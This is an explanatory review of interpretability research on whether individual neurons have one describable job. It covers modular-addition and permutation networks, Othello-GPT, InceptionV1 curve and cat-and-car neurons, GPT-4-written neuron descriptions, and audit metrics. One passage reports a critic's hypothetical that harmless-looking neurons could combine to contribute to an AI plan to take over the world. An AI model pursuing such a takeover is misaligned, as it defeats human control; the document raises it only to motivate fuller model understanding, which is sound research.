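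In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the Clock does not arise naturally in practice. They assume that every neuron's pre-activation is a wave in a plus a wave in b. They prove that a group of neurons at one frequency then receives only the midpoint of the points for a and b if the two waves have the same phase in each neuron, and receives both points separately if the phases are independent. The group does not receive the Clock's single point at the angle of the sum in either case.

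They then examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. In a group of neurons from the supposed Clock, two directions explained over 99% of the variance in the pre-activations, and the inputs formed a filled disc, as midpoints do. The supposed Pizza gave almost the same results. In hundreds of newly trained networks, neurons in both designs tended to fire most strongly when a and b were close together on the circle, as equal phases would produce.

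Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also repeated both of the earlier tests, measuring gradients on every combination of inputs and answer, whereas Zhong and colleagues had used a random 100. Neither test always separated the two designs, but the scores still differed considerably on average. On a scale where zero means identical distributions, the gradient scores of the two designs were 0.78 apart, while those of the ordinary-attention design and a simpler network that just adds the two points were 0.97 apart. The two designs' scores for dependence on a − b were only 0.21 apart. A few neurons in the ordinary-attention networks also had a wave in a + b before ReLU, which requires the kind of multiplication in the Clock explanation.

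The claim that the two network designs use separate algorithms was too strong, and the evidence now favours a difference of degree. Ordinary attention does some of the multiplication, but the neurons do most of it in both designs. Later evidence has not changed the description of a first-layer neuron as responding at one frequency.

### Combining shuffles

Researchers trained networks to combine permutations, which are rearrangements of a fixed number of objects, such as cups in a row. Three cups have six permutations, including the one that leaves every cup in place. Performing one permutation after another has the same effect as some single permutation, which the network must identify. Unlike in addition, the order matters. Swapping the cups in positions 1 and 2 and then those in positions 2 and 3 moves the first cup to position 3, but the reverse order moves it to position 2.

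The six shuffles form a group: combining any two gives another of the six, and each has one that undoes it. A subgroup is a smaller set with the same properties, such as the two shuffles that leave the third cup in place. Following both of these with the same extra shuffle gives a coset, a shifted copy of the subgroup. If the extra shuffle swaps positions 2 and 3, the coset contains the two shuffles that move the third cup to position 2. Doing the extra shuffle first gives a different kind of coset, which sorts shuffles by where the cup that ends up in position 3 started.

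*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explained these networks through representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each shuffle so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the shuffles. For three cups, we can label the corners of an equilateral triangle 1, 2 and 3 and use the 2-by-2 matrices that rotate or reflect the triangle onto itself. This representation is irreducible, meaning it does not split into smaller ones. Another, called the sign representation, assigns 1 to shuffles made from an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest.

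On their account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs and multiplies them using its ReLU neurons. To score each possible answer, it multiplies this product by the inverse of the answer's matrix and adds up the diagonal entries. In the triangle example, the right answer scores 2, the three that differ from it by a swap score 0, and the other two score −1. Modular addition is a special case in which all the matrices are rotations and the method is the Clock.

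Chughtai and colleagues studied a network with 128 neurons trained on the 120 shuffles of five objects. It used only two irreducible representations. Seven neurons handled the sign representation, 119 handled the four-dimensional standard representation, and two never fired. The scores predicted from these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Removing the part of the activations that matched the product's matrix in the standard representation raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55.

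However, that part made up only 11.3% of the variance in the standard neurons. Most of the rest came from the matrices of the two separate inputs. Chughtai and colleagues had shown that information about the product was present and necessary, but had not shown how ReLU neurons could multiply two 4-by-4 matrices.

### Neurons that detect cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks of the same design and reached a different conclusion. Their main clue came from a histogram of one neuron's pre-activations, where the part that depended on the first input took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of a subgroup.

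A three-cup example illustrates their account of such a neuron. Suppose the neuron tests whether the combined shuffle moves the first cup to position 3. The first shuffle moves that cup to some position, and the second shuffle moves the cup at some position to position 3. The test passes exactly when these two positions are the same. The neuron gives positions 1, 2 and 3 the values 2, 0 and −2, and subtracts the value for the second shuffle from the value for the first.

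| The first shuffle moves the cup to | The second fills position 3 from 1 | From 2 | From 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Position 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Position 3 | −4 | −2 | 0 |

The pre-activation is zero whenever the combined shuffle moves the first cup to position 3, and nonzero otherwise. After ReLU, the neuron fires in only three of the six nonzero cases, so another neuron with opposite signs has to fire in the other three. When either neuron fires, the network can rule out every answer that moves the first cup to position 3. With enough neurons of this kind, only one possible answer remains.

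Stander and colleagues checked every neuron in 128 networks trained on five objects and 100 trained on six against every subgroup. Over 99.2% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than they did overall, and most of these showed almost no variation within those cosets.

Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which according to the coset explanation lets one neuron cover all six nonzero cases, reduced the average loss from 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.69 × 10⁻¹³. Reversing the signs of both inputs' contributions left accuracy at 100%, but reversing only one reduced it to zero. The study found no evidence of matrix multiplication except in the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers.

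They argued that cosets could also explain the match between the logits and the matrix scores. Suppose a network scores each answer by the number of cups that answer sends to the same place as the right answer does. With three cups, the right answer scores 3, the three answers that differ from it by one swap score 1, and the other two score 0. Each of these is one more than the matrix score. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the network's probabilities, so in this example no measurement of the output could distinguish the two explanations.

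### A unified account with a guarantee

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that each earlier account was incomplete. The coset account allows the values 3, 1 and −1 for the three positions, because they would produce the same entries in the table above. But these values average 1, which introduces a second representation, one that treats all shuffles alike. The coset account does not explain why real neurons use only one representation.

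In Wu and colleagues' account, the matrices of a representation move a fixed set of points onto one another. For three cups, these points are the corners of a triangle. If the triangle stands on a side of length 4, with corner 1 on the right, corner 2 at the top and corner 3 on the left, the corners' horizontal positions are 2, 0 and −2, which are the values in the example. The neuron's weight for the first shuffle is corner 1's horizontal position after that shuffle. The weight is the same for every shuffle in a coset because it depends only on where corner 1 goes, and it belongs to one representation because a 2-by-2 matrix moves the corner.

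The account also says that neurons work together in sets, and that a complete set needs a neuron for every pair of points. The standard representation of five objects has five points, so it needs at least 25 neurons. Another four-dimensional representation has at least ten points, so it needs at least 100. This difference explains why networks learn the standard representation much more often than the other, a question Chughtai and colleagues had left open.

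Wu and colleagues compared the explanations by turning each one into a guarantee of accuracy. They built an idealised version of a trained network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculated how far the right answer leads in that version and how much the real network's logits could differ from it. If the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must get that input right. As in Yip and colleagues' work, the calculation also has to be quicker than running the network on every input.

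The coset account guaranteed no accuracy above 0% for any of the 100 networks trained on five objects. Wu and colleagues' account guaranteed 50.4% on average, with guarantees close to 100% for about half of the networks and zero for most of the others. Many of the failures had a visible cause, such as missing pairs of points. Computing the guarantee took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every input.

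A guarantee of 0% does not refute an explanation. Wu and colleagues had to assume the worst wherever the coset account left something unspecified, and they acknowledge that some of these assumptions may have been too pessimistic. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network they knew the coset account could not describe. The results were in the same direction as before, so those interventions provide only weak support for the coset account.

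Researchers now tend to treat the two original accounts as partial descriptions of one structure. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues with unifying them and derives an essentially equivalent structure for longer sequences of inputs. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets* (2026) builds on the same connection between cosets and representations. Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues both made correct observations about single neurons, but the claim that the network explicitly multiplies matrices has not held up. About half the networks trained on five objects still lack a verified explanation.

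### A rule for flipping discs in Othello

A researcher who studied Othello-GPT for a bachelor's thesis had good reason to think that its neurons apply rules for capturing discs. In one game, the neurons in layer 1 changed D3 from "mine" to "theirs", and the researcher traced the change to a single neuron, L1N1411. Its weights suggest that it fires when a new disc on F5, G6 or H7 captures a line of discs that ends at C2, where the opponent already has a disc. In another randomly chosen example, a single neuron again accounted for the change, and its weights were of the expected kind.

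The general hypothesis was that each flipping rule has its own neurons. A rule specifies the square where a line ends, the line's direction, and the number of discs captured. The researcher assigned a neuron to a rule if the neuron's average activation over 10,000 games was at least 0.17 higher when the rule applied. Many rules had a few neurons, and some rules had a large number in later layers.

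To test the hypothesis, the researcher worked out which rules applied at a given move, kept the neurons assigned to them, and set all the others to their averages. If the hypothesis was right, the probes should still have shown the same discs changing sides. Keeping the rule neurons did no better than the baseline of setting every neuron to its average, except in later layers, where so many neurons had a rule that the test left much of the layer intact. The setup did work for the original example with L1N1411.

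The researcher concluded that the hypothesis had failed, and saw this as mild evidence against the view that Othello-GPT's neurons apply many independent rules. The experiment covered only one family of rules, and the researcher could not rule out a programming error.

The test may also have failed because of how neurons were assigned to rules. A neuron that averages 1.0 when a rule applies and 0.8 when it doesn't would pass the threshold, though its activation is weak evidence that the rule applies. The test was also strict, since the selected neurons had to reproduce the flips almost alone. The activity of neuron L1N421, for example, consistently matches its rule, but the neuron accounts for only part of the change to one square. Neurons like this could be common, and the test would still fail if other neurons produced the rest of the change.

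Other results from the same thesis suggest that neurons are only part of how the network tracks the board. Attention heads seem to copy each disc's owner from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. A simplified version of this copying agreed with the real attention layers on 82% of occupied squares. If the network carries most of the board forward from move to move, neurons may mainly correct what the attention heads copy. A list of flipping rules would then leave out much of how the network tracks the board.

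This result is consistent with Singh and colleagues' ablations, which showed that neurons selected by their rules contribute to predicting particular moves, because a neuron can contribute to a prediction without producing a change in the board on its own. The two examples that suggested the hypothesis were real, but they were too few to show that most flips happen this way. The researcher later wrote that it would have been better to check randomly chosen rules first.

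### The missing curves

The ten curve neurons in InceptionV1 left gaps between their preferred orientations. If neurons were the only units that mattered, the network would have had little means of representing curves in those gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* looked for them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of directions:

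x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here x is the list of activations at one position in an image, b is a fixed list, each d is a direction and each f is that direction's strength. In this case there are eight times as many directions as neurons, but a penalty on the strengths keeps most strengths at zero for any one input. Researchers call these directions features.

The autoencoder learned from photographs, with no instruction to look for curves. Some of its features responded to the drawn curves from the original study almost exactly as the known curve neurons did. Others responded most strongly to orientations in the gaps. The drawings provide a separate check on these features because they were not used in training.

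The method also divided neuron 3b:359, which responds to curves at two very different orientations. It found a feature for each orientation and a third that responded to both. With a stronger penalty, the third feature weakened and the other two grew, which suggests that the third was a product of the method. But researchers choose the penalty, so this result does not settle how many features the network has.

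These results revise the claim about the curve detector family, because the full set of curve detectors includes directions spread across multiple neurons, some of which look polysemantic when examined individually. A catalogue of only the clear curve neurons would miss part of what the layer represents.

The evidence about the ten neurons still stands. Neuron 3b:379 responds to the same drawings as before, and its incoming weights still follow a curve. Some features closely match known neurons, which supports the original descriptions because the method that found those features does not favour single neurons.

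The case for the new features is less complete. The paper presents selected examples rather than a systematic survey. It also reports no ablations of the new curve features and no analysis of their outgoing weights, so it is unclear whether later layers use them as they use the curve neurons. The autoencoder saw only one of the parallel branches in layer 3b, and later experiments found that many features extend across branches. Curve features were among the most concentrated in that branch, but even the most concentrated features had only about 80% of their positive weight there. The directions found for the missing curves may therefore be incomplete.

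## Audits of how many neurons have one describable job

Researchers chose the curve neurons for study because they looked clear, so success with them doesn't tell us how common such neurons are. Researchers could count them in the two smaller networks. A single-frequency formula fitted 433 of the 512 neurons in the modular-addition network well, and decision trees fitted 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer of Othello-GPT. Language models are harder to audit because they have hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, and nobody can list in advance the properties of text that they might respond to. Anthropic (2023) summed up the common view at the time that the neuron is not a natural unit for people to understand, because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs.

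### Descriptions written by GPT-4

In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. For each neuron, GPT-4 received passages that strongly activated the neuron, with the activation at each token (a word or piece of a word), and wrote a short description. Using only this description, GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activation at every token in other passages. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

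To see what this score rewards, suppose a neuron fires strongly for Toronto and weakly for Montreal, and GPT-4 describes it as responding to cities.

| Token | She | flew | from | Toronto | to | Montreal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Predicted from "cities" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The correlation is 0.77, although the description is badly wrong about Montreal. Another 94 tokens with no cities and no firing would raise the correlation to 0.83, because correct predictions of no firing also count toward the score.

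Of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, 5,203 (1.7%) had a description that scored above 0.7. At that score, activations predicted from the description account for about half of the variance in the neuron's actual activations. The scoring passages included both random passages and ones that strongly activated the neuron, and far fewer neurons scored above 0.7 on random passages alone.

A neuron with one job can still get a low score, because GPT-4 may have described it poorly or made poor predictions from a good description. The 1.7% is the share of neurons that this procedure could describe, so the true share with one job could be much higher.

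### New sentences and swapped activations

The true share could also be lower if descriptions with high scores are wrong. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons in two ways. They first treated each description as a claim that the neuron fires for all text that mentions a concept and for no other text, and counted both kinds of error on new inputs. In the invented example, a sentence about Montreal would show that the description "cities" is wrong.

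Their second test was an intervention in which they copied the neuron's activation from one input into the model's run on another, then checked whether the output changed as the neuron's description implied. For instance, if a neuron represents the year in a sentence, copying in its activation from a sentence about 1995 should push the model towards answers that fit 1995.

Even the descriptions to which GPT-4's procedure assigned the most confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect. The errors are stronger evidence against the descriptions, because a neuron can match its description perfectly and still have little effect on its own if many others perform the same function, as in the modular-addition networks. This redundancy can't explain the errors on new inputs, which concern only when the neuron fires.

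### The cat-and-car neuron again

In October 2026, Cammarata proposed in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons have one main job and that researchers had misread the best-known evidence against this. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had worked on the GPT-4 study three years earlier. He had also helped write *Zoom In*, the 2020 essay that made neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1 the standard example of a polysemantic neuron.

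The neuron fires for cats and for the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks both excite it because they contain a V shape. A cat's face narrows to a point, as does the front of a car seen at an angle. According to the essay, quoted by thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, this was obvious within seconds once Cammarata looked at the familiar images and asked what single thing they might show.

The neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds V-shaped flames to the images that excite it, and HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the nose of a bullet train. Round shapes suppress the neuron.

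The flames and pool tables are the best evidence, because a detector of cats and cars should not respond to either. A fox looks too much like a cat to help. The dobermann and the snail's shell don't separate the two hypotheses either, since neither is a cat or a car, but the dobermann rules out a detector of animal faces in general. The examples don't include a cat without a V shape. If a photograph of a cat with a rounded outline still excited the neuron, the V shape could not be the whole explanation.

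Cammarata has already moved some way towards a mixed description. HeadTopics reports that a 30 October revision of the essay says the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is their common feature. Older accounts, such as AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons*, also list cat legs among the neuron's triggers. If the V shape doesn't explain the response to legs too, they count as a second trigger.

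Drawn shapes could test this reading, as they did for the curve neurons. A researcher could draw a V, vary its angle, and round off its point in stages. But layer 4e is much later in the network than the curve neurons' layer, and late units in AlexNet responded weakly to plain white shapes whatever their form. Photographs edited to change the outline but keep the fur and colours would probably be a fairer test.

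Cammarata also withdraws the main example of superposition from *Zoom In*, the car feature that seemed to be spread over neurons for dogs. Cammarata reports that no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination, and knows of no other published case. This removes the evidence that made superposition persuasive in InceptionV1, but it does not show that the network never spreads a feature over several neurons. The curve features found with a sparse autoencoder still seem to be spread this way, though nobody has shown that later layers use them either.

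### Offshoots instead of mixtures

If neurons don't pack unrelated things together, there must be another reason their triggers often look unrelated. Cammarata's explanation is recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects, and then things related to those, as training continues. In one example, a language model's neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated.

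Superposition and recursive generalization make different predictions about networks with too few neurons. Under superposition, a smaller network should combine more unrelated things, since it only needs to avoid combining things that often occur together. Under recursive generalization, it should use broader categories. Cammarata trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 over a 300-fold range of sizes and saw broader categories in the smaller networks. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular cars.

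Retraining also changed the network's last layer. Cammarata found almost no interpretable neurons there in the original InceptionV1, but with later improvements to the architecture, and the same size and training data, 99–100% were easy to interpret. A shortage of neurons therefore can't explain why the original layer was so hard to interpret. The strength of this evidence depends on who judged the neurons and by what rule, since someone expecting a single theme will probably find one more often than someone who isn't.

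Cammarata's best examples depend less on the observer's judgment. One neuron in a frontier language model fired mostly for "pr", but also for some Bengali and for web addresses written in Base64 (a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits). The decoded addresses contained "pr" words, and the Bengali had the same explanation. Decoding is mechanical, so it could easily have produced words without "pr" and refuted the idea that the neuron's one job is to detect "pr".

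The "iy" neuron is a less convincing example of a neuron with one job. Each step in its growth makes sense, but the first and last triggers share no property that a person could look for in new text. Recursive generalization explains how such a neuron arose but doesn't predict what else will excite it. A researcher who knew that it responded to "iy" and "diy" might just as readily have expected it to respond to "diyas", the plural of a kind of oil lamp, as to "do it yourself".

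### Why 1.7% and 90% are different measurements

The essay contrasts the low figures of 2023 with much higher ones from modern audits. Besides the 1.7% for GPT-2 XL, it cites Anthropic's study of a small one-layer model. The median neuron in that study scored 0 out of 14 on a rubric, which meant the rater could form no hypothesis about it. In Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

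A pole is one end of a neuron's activation range. Neurons in Qwen3-32B can have strongly negative or strongly positive activations, and Cammarata counts the two poles separately. Hindustan Times also reports a new figure for GPT-2 XL, where about 70% of neurons in a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

| | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Neuron | Neuron | Pole |
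| Requirement | Predicted activations correlate above 0.7 with real ones | One main meaning | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| Share that met it | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

The first and last columns differ in model, unit and requirement, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% can't be attributed to any one of these differences. Thezvi also points out that the comparison is not like-for-like.

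Counting poles (the two ends of a neuron) instead of neurons makes a large difference by itself. If 90% of poles have one job and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles have one job in only 81% of neurons. Many of those neurons would still have two jobs, one at each pole. Counting poles is defensible, since the two poles push the output in opposite directions and later layers can tell them apart, but the result is not a percentage of neurons.

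The 1.7% and 70% figures both concern the same model, GPT-2 XL. A random sample of 500 gives a margin of error of about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap. Part of it must come from better describers, since Cammarata worked with much more capable AI tools than GPT-4. The rest may come from the stricter requirement in 2023, when a description had to let someone predict how strongly the neuron fired at every token. A neuron can have one main meaning even if nobody can predict its weak activations.

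An auditor who looked only at the strongest activations of InceptionV1's neuron 3b:379 would conclude that it has one job, but curves of any kind accounted for only 55% of its expected activation.

Cammarata acknowledges that weak activations affect the count. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people associated with Trump. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97% in small samples. Cammarata also calls the audits preliminary and says a single score matters little, but kept the number in because early readers felt lost without one.

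### What counts as one meaning

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines "one meaning" too loosely. According to IBTimes UK, several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

In the essay, Cammarata anticipates part of this objection by arguing that when a neuron means two or three things, the network has put them together because it treats them as similar, and that polysemanticity often reflects the observer's lack of an explanation. On this view, why two related idioms in different languages share a neuron matters more than whether they count as one thing or two.

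That answers a question about how networks learn, but it doesn't justify the 90% figure. If the figure depends on whether "iy" and "do it yourself" count as one thing, readers need to know how the auditor counted them. The argument is also somewhat circular, because a neuron can't be tested for whether it groups similar things if the only evidence that they are similar is that the neuron groups them.

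Nanda also objects that a good description of part of what a neuron does guarantees nothing about the rest, and that a harmless neuron might contribute to dangerous behaviour in combination with others. In Hindustan Times's example, the neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. HeadTopics reports Nanda's related argument that researchers have to explain how neurons connect to form circuits.

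In the dispute over Clock and Pizza, good descriptions of single neurons also did not settle how the network added. The share of neurons with a good description therefore differs from the share of the model that researchers understand. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models, which is compatible with Cammarata's 90%. *Media Monitor* also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford, one of Huang's co-authors on the 2023 tests of GPT-4's descriptions, regards the essay as little more than a hunch.

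### Predicting activations from the description

In November, a companion paper from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026), put descriptions through harder tests in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its neurons for each token. The team first switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations each time the model ran, which raised its loss by only 2.9%.

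This result supports judging neurons mainly by their strong activations. But because the loss is averaged over ordinary text, a weak activation that mattered a great deal in one passage in a million would barely change the loss, so the result doesn't resolve Nanda's worry about rare behaviour.

Tigges and colleagues also group a neuron's firings by their causal connections, which are easier to measure than meaning. For each firing, they trace which earlier neurons drove the neuron and which later neurons used its output. They call each group a mode. Firings on two texts that look unrelated can belong to one mode if the network handles the texts in the same way. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for the overwhelming share of their causal effect.

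Comparing connections is better than asking whether two texts seem similar, because the connections exist whether or not anyone sees a theme. Any method of grouping still requires choosing how alike two sets of connections must be. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. One example is a Colorado neuron with a rare second mode for tornadoes, which a modest sample of its firings could easily miss.

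AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Tigges and colleagues tested these descriptions in several ways. A model that had only a neuron's description was 95% accurate at distinguishing random text from passages in which the neuron fires. It could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection.

The most demanding test was a substitution like the one with polynomials in the modular-addition network. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron's activations, which damaged the model's predictions, then substituted activations that a model had predicted from the neuron's description. For strong activations, this reversed 73% of the damage they counted as restorable.

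Unlike the correlation used in 2023, the substitution gives most weight to errors that affect later layers. A description that confused Toronto with Montreal would score much lower only if the rest of the model responded differently to the two cities. The result covers only strong activations, though, and at 73% the descriptions still miss a sizeable part of the neurons' effect.

### What a neuron adds to the output

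Most of these audits start from what makes a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written during a fellowship at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead looked at what each neuron contributes to the output through its outgoing weights.

One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the token "John" more likely both in a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An auditor who looked only at the neuron's inputs would have to find something these two unrelated contexts have in common. The neuron's automatic description, which is based on when it fires, does not mention John.

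Similarly, a tool that judged the Titanic neuron only by the preceding text reported unrelated jobs for it, but in many of those cases the neuron was detecting that "boat" came next. Some neurons that looked polysemantic in earlier audits may therefore have had a simple job that the auditors were not looking for.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also found that neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers, which makes it easier to describe a neuron's effect without a separate dictionary for each layer.

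The 1% is not a count of polysemantic neurons, because it would exclude a neuron that contributed different concepts in different contexts but never two at once. "Adds John" is a better unifying description than "V shape" because it is a claim about the neuron's outgoing weights, which a researcher can check without choosing any images or texts. The frequencies of the modular-addition neurons passed the same kind of check.

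Shone and Dunlap's work on facts may also explain why the interventions of 2023 achieved so little. The two researchers usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to that fact. A neuron in such a group could have an accurate description and still show almost no effect when a researcher swapped its activation alone. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, likewise found that about 100 neurons together could control one of a model's behaviours. The 28 addition neurons in Llama are another small group of this kind. Arora, Wu and colleagues also report that a model's computations can be described about as compactly with neurons as with sparse autoencoder features.

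Researchers can also test descriptions by using them to choose neurons for a task. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute, without training on labelled examples. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, though usually less well than trained classifiers. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods. These results are evidence that the descriptions were informative, because a wrong description would have led to a useless neuron. They are weaker evidence about the typical neuron, because a search through hundreds of thousands of neurons needs only a few good ones to succeed.

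### Descriptions that fit too much

A broad enough description will fit any neuron. The problem is worse because a network may use concepts that people don't recognise, as a comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. A researcher who knew little thermodynamics, for instance, might see only unrelated examples in a direction that tracks entropy. This may well be true, but it also lets anyone claim that a neuron with seemingly unrelated triggers has a single job that people don't recognise.

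Tests against random text do little to prevent this. Suppose a neuron fires on 100 passages out of a million, and 95 of those 100 mention Colorado while the other five mention other American places. The invented figures below compare three descriptions of the neuron. The detection score is how accurately a description distinguishes passages that excite the neuron from an equal number of random passages that don't.

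| Description | Passages it covers | Firing passages among them | Detection score | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 120 | 95 | 97.5% | 79% |
| Places in the United States | 10,000 | 100 | 99.5% | 1% |
| Proper names | 300,000 | 100 | 85% | 0.03% |

The second description has the best detection score, although it is wrong about 99% of the passages it covers. It covers the last five firing passages, and its errors barely lower the score because few random passages mention an American place. Descriptions that are far too broad can therefore reach 95% accuracy against random text, like the accuracy Tigges and colleagues report. Passages about Texas and Utah would be a much harder test than random ones. Their substitution test also helps expose overly broad descriptions, since a model that predicted firing for every American place would put many false activations into the network.

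Auditors can measure their own leniency too. Tigges and colleagues include random directions as a baseline for their modes. For descriptions in words, an auditor could mix the top-activating examples of two unrelated neurons and present them to the describer as if they came from one neuron. The share of these decoys that the describer credits with one main job is the false-pass rate, f. If the describer also recognises every pole that really has one job, the true share t follows from the observed share:

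observed share = t + (1 − t) · f

If 90% of neurons passed the audit and 10% of decoys also passed, the true share of neurons with one describable job would be about 89%. That share would be 80% if half of the decoys passed, and 50% if 80% of them passed.

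## Requirements for a well-validated neuron hypothesis

An auditor can use decoys to estimate how many descriptions in a large batch are wrong, but not to identify which ones. To find out whether a specific description of a neuron is right, a researcher needs a falsifiable claim and tests that would show if it is false.

### A claim that could fail

"Neuron 3b:379 detects curves" is too vague to test. If the neuron fires for a nearly straight edge, a defender can call the edge a slight curve, and if it doesn't fire for a real curve, the defender can say the curve was too faint. A testable version specifies the inputs, the range of activations and the effect. With invented numbers, it could claim that in ImageNet photographs, at least 90% of the neuron's pre-activations above 500 come from curves within 45 degrees of its preferred orientation. It could also claim that zeroing the neuron weakens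 the circle detectors in layer 4a more than the other neurons there. Fixing these numbers before the test keeps the researcher from adjusting the claim to fit the result.

A hypothesis should state the range of activations it covers, though this is easy to leave out. The strongest activations of neuron 3b:379 indicated curves much more reliably than the weaker ones did, so a claim with no stated range could seem right or wrong depending on which activations someone checks.

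The measurement also has to match the claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), for example, warns against reporting that a network computes a variable only because a probe can read it.

### False alarms and misses

A neuron can respond to nearly every instance of a feature and still be wrong most of the times it fires. Suppose a feature is present in 1% of inputs, and a neuron fires on 90% of those and on 2% of the rest. Out of 100,000 inputs:

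| | Neuron fires | Neuron doesn't fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Feature absent | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |

The neuron's recall is 90%, but its precision is 900 out of 2,880, or about 31%. Precision is low because the 2% false-alarm rate applies to the inputs without the feature, which are 99 times as numerous as those with it. To reach a precision of 90% at the same recall, the neuron would have to fire on only about 0.1% of the inputs without the feature.

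A test set with equal numbers of inputs with and without the feature would hide this problem, because the same neuron would have a precision of 98% on it. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. The neuron's firing matches the feature's presence or absence on 97.9% of the inputs in the table, but a neuron that never fired would match on 99%.

The neuron can still be useful to the network despite its low precision. If a second neuron had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, the feature would be present in 95% of the cases where both fired, so later layers could use the pair to detect it reliably. But "fires when the feature is present" would still be a poor description of either neuron, because most of its firings would happen when the feature is absent.

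(These definitions treat the neuron as a detector of the feature. Studies that treat the description as a prediction of the neuron swap the two names, and the precision figures for the Colorado neuron follow that convention.)

### Checking the score

Many published scores miss one of two kinds of error, descriptions that are too narrow or descriptions that are too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tests 18 scores by corrupting the labels that mark where a concept is present. A useful score should fall in both of its checks. The first removes half of the labels at random, which simulates a description that is too narrow. The second adds false labels at random until there are twice as many, which simulates one that is too broad.

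The table applies the checks to an ideal neuron that fires on exactly the 1,000 inputs out of 100,000 that contain its concept.

| Score | Correct labels | Half removed | Number doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Recall | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 100% | 99.5% | 99% |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Precision doesn't detect descriptions that are too broad, and recall doesn't detect ones that are too narrow. Accuracy barely changes in either case, especially when the concept is rare. Only five of the 18 scores passed both checks: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union (the number of inputs where the concept is present and the neuron fires, divided by the number where at least one of these happens). Rare concepts explain most of the failures. In simulations where the concept appeared in more than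 10% of inputs, nearly every score could detect descriptions that were too broad.

The way inputs are sampled can also make a good score misleading. With ordinary sampling, adding false labels lowered the correlation for 99.9% of neurons. When half of the sample came from the inputs that activated the neuron most, as in OpenAI's 2023 study, the correlation fell for only 60% of neurons. This helps explain why Huang and colleagues found so many errors in descriptions that had scored well.

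Tests that generate images from a neuron's description are biased toward descriptions that are too narrow. If a neuron responds to all cats but its description is "Siamese cats", every generated picture will excite it, and none will show the other cats it responds to.

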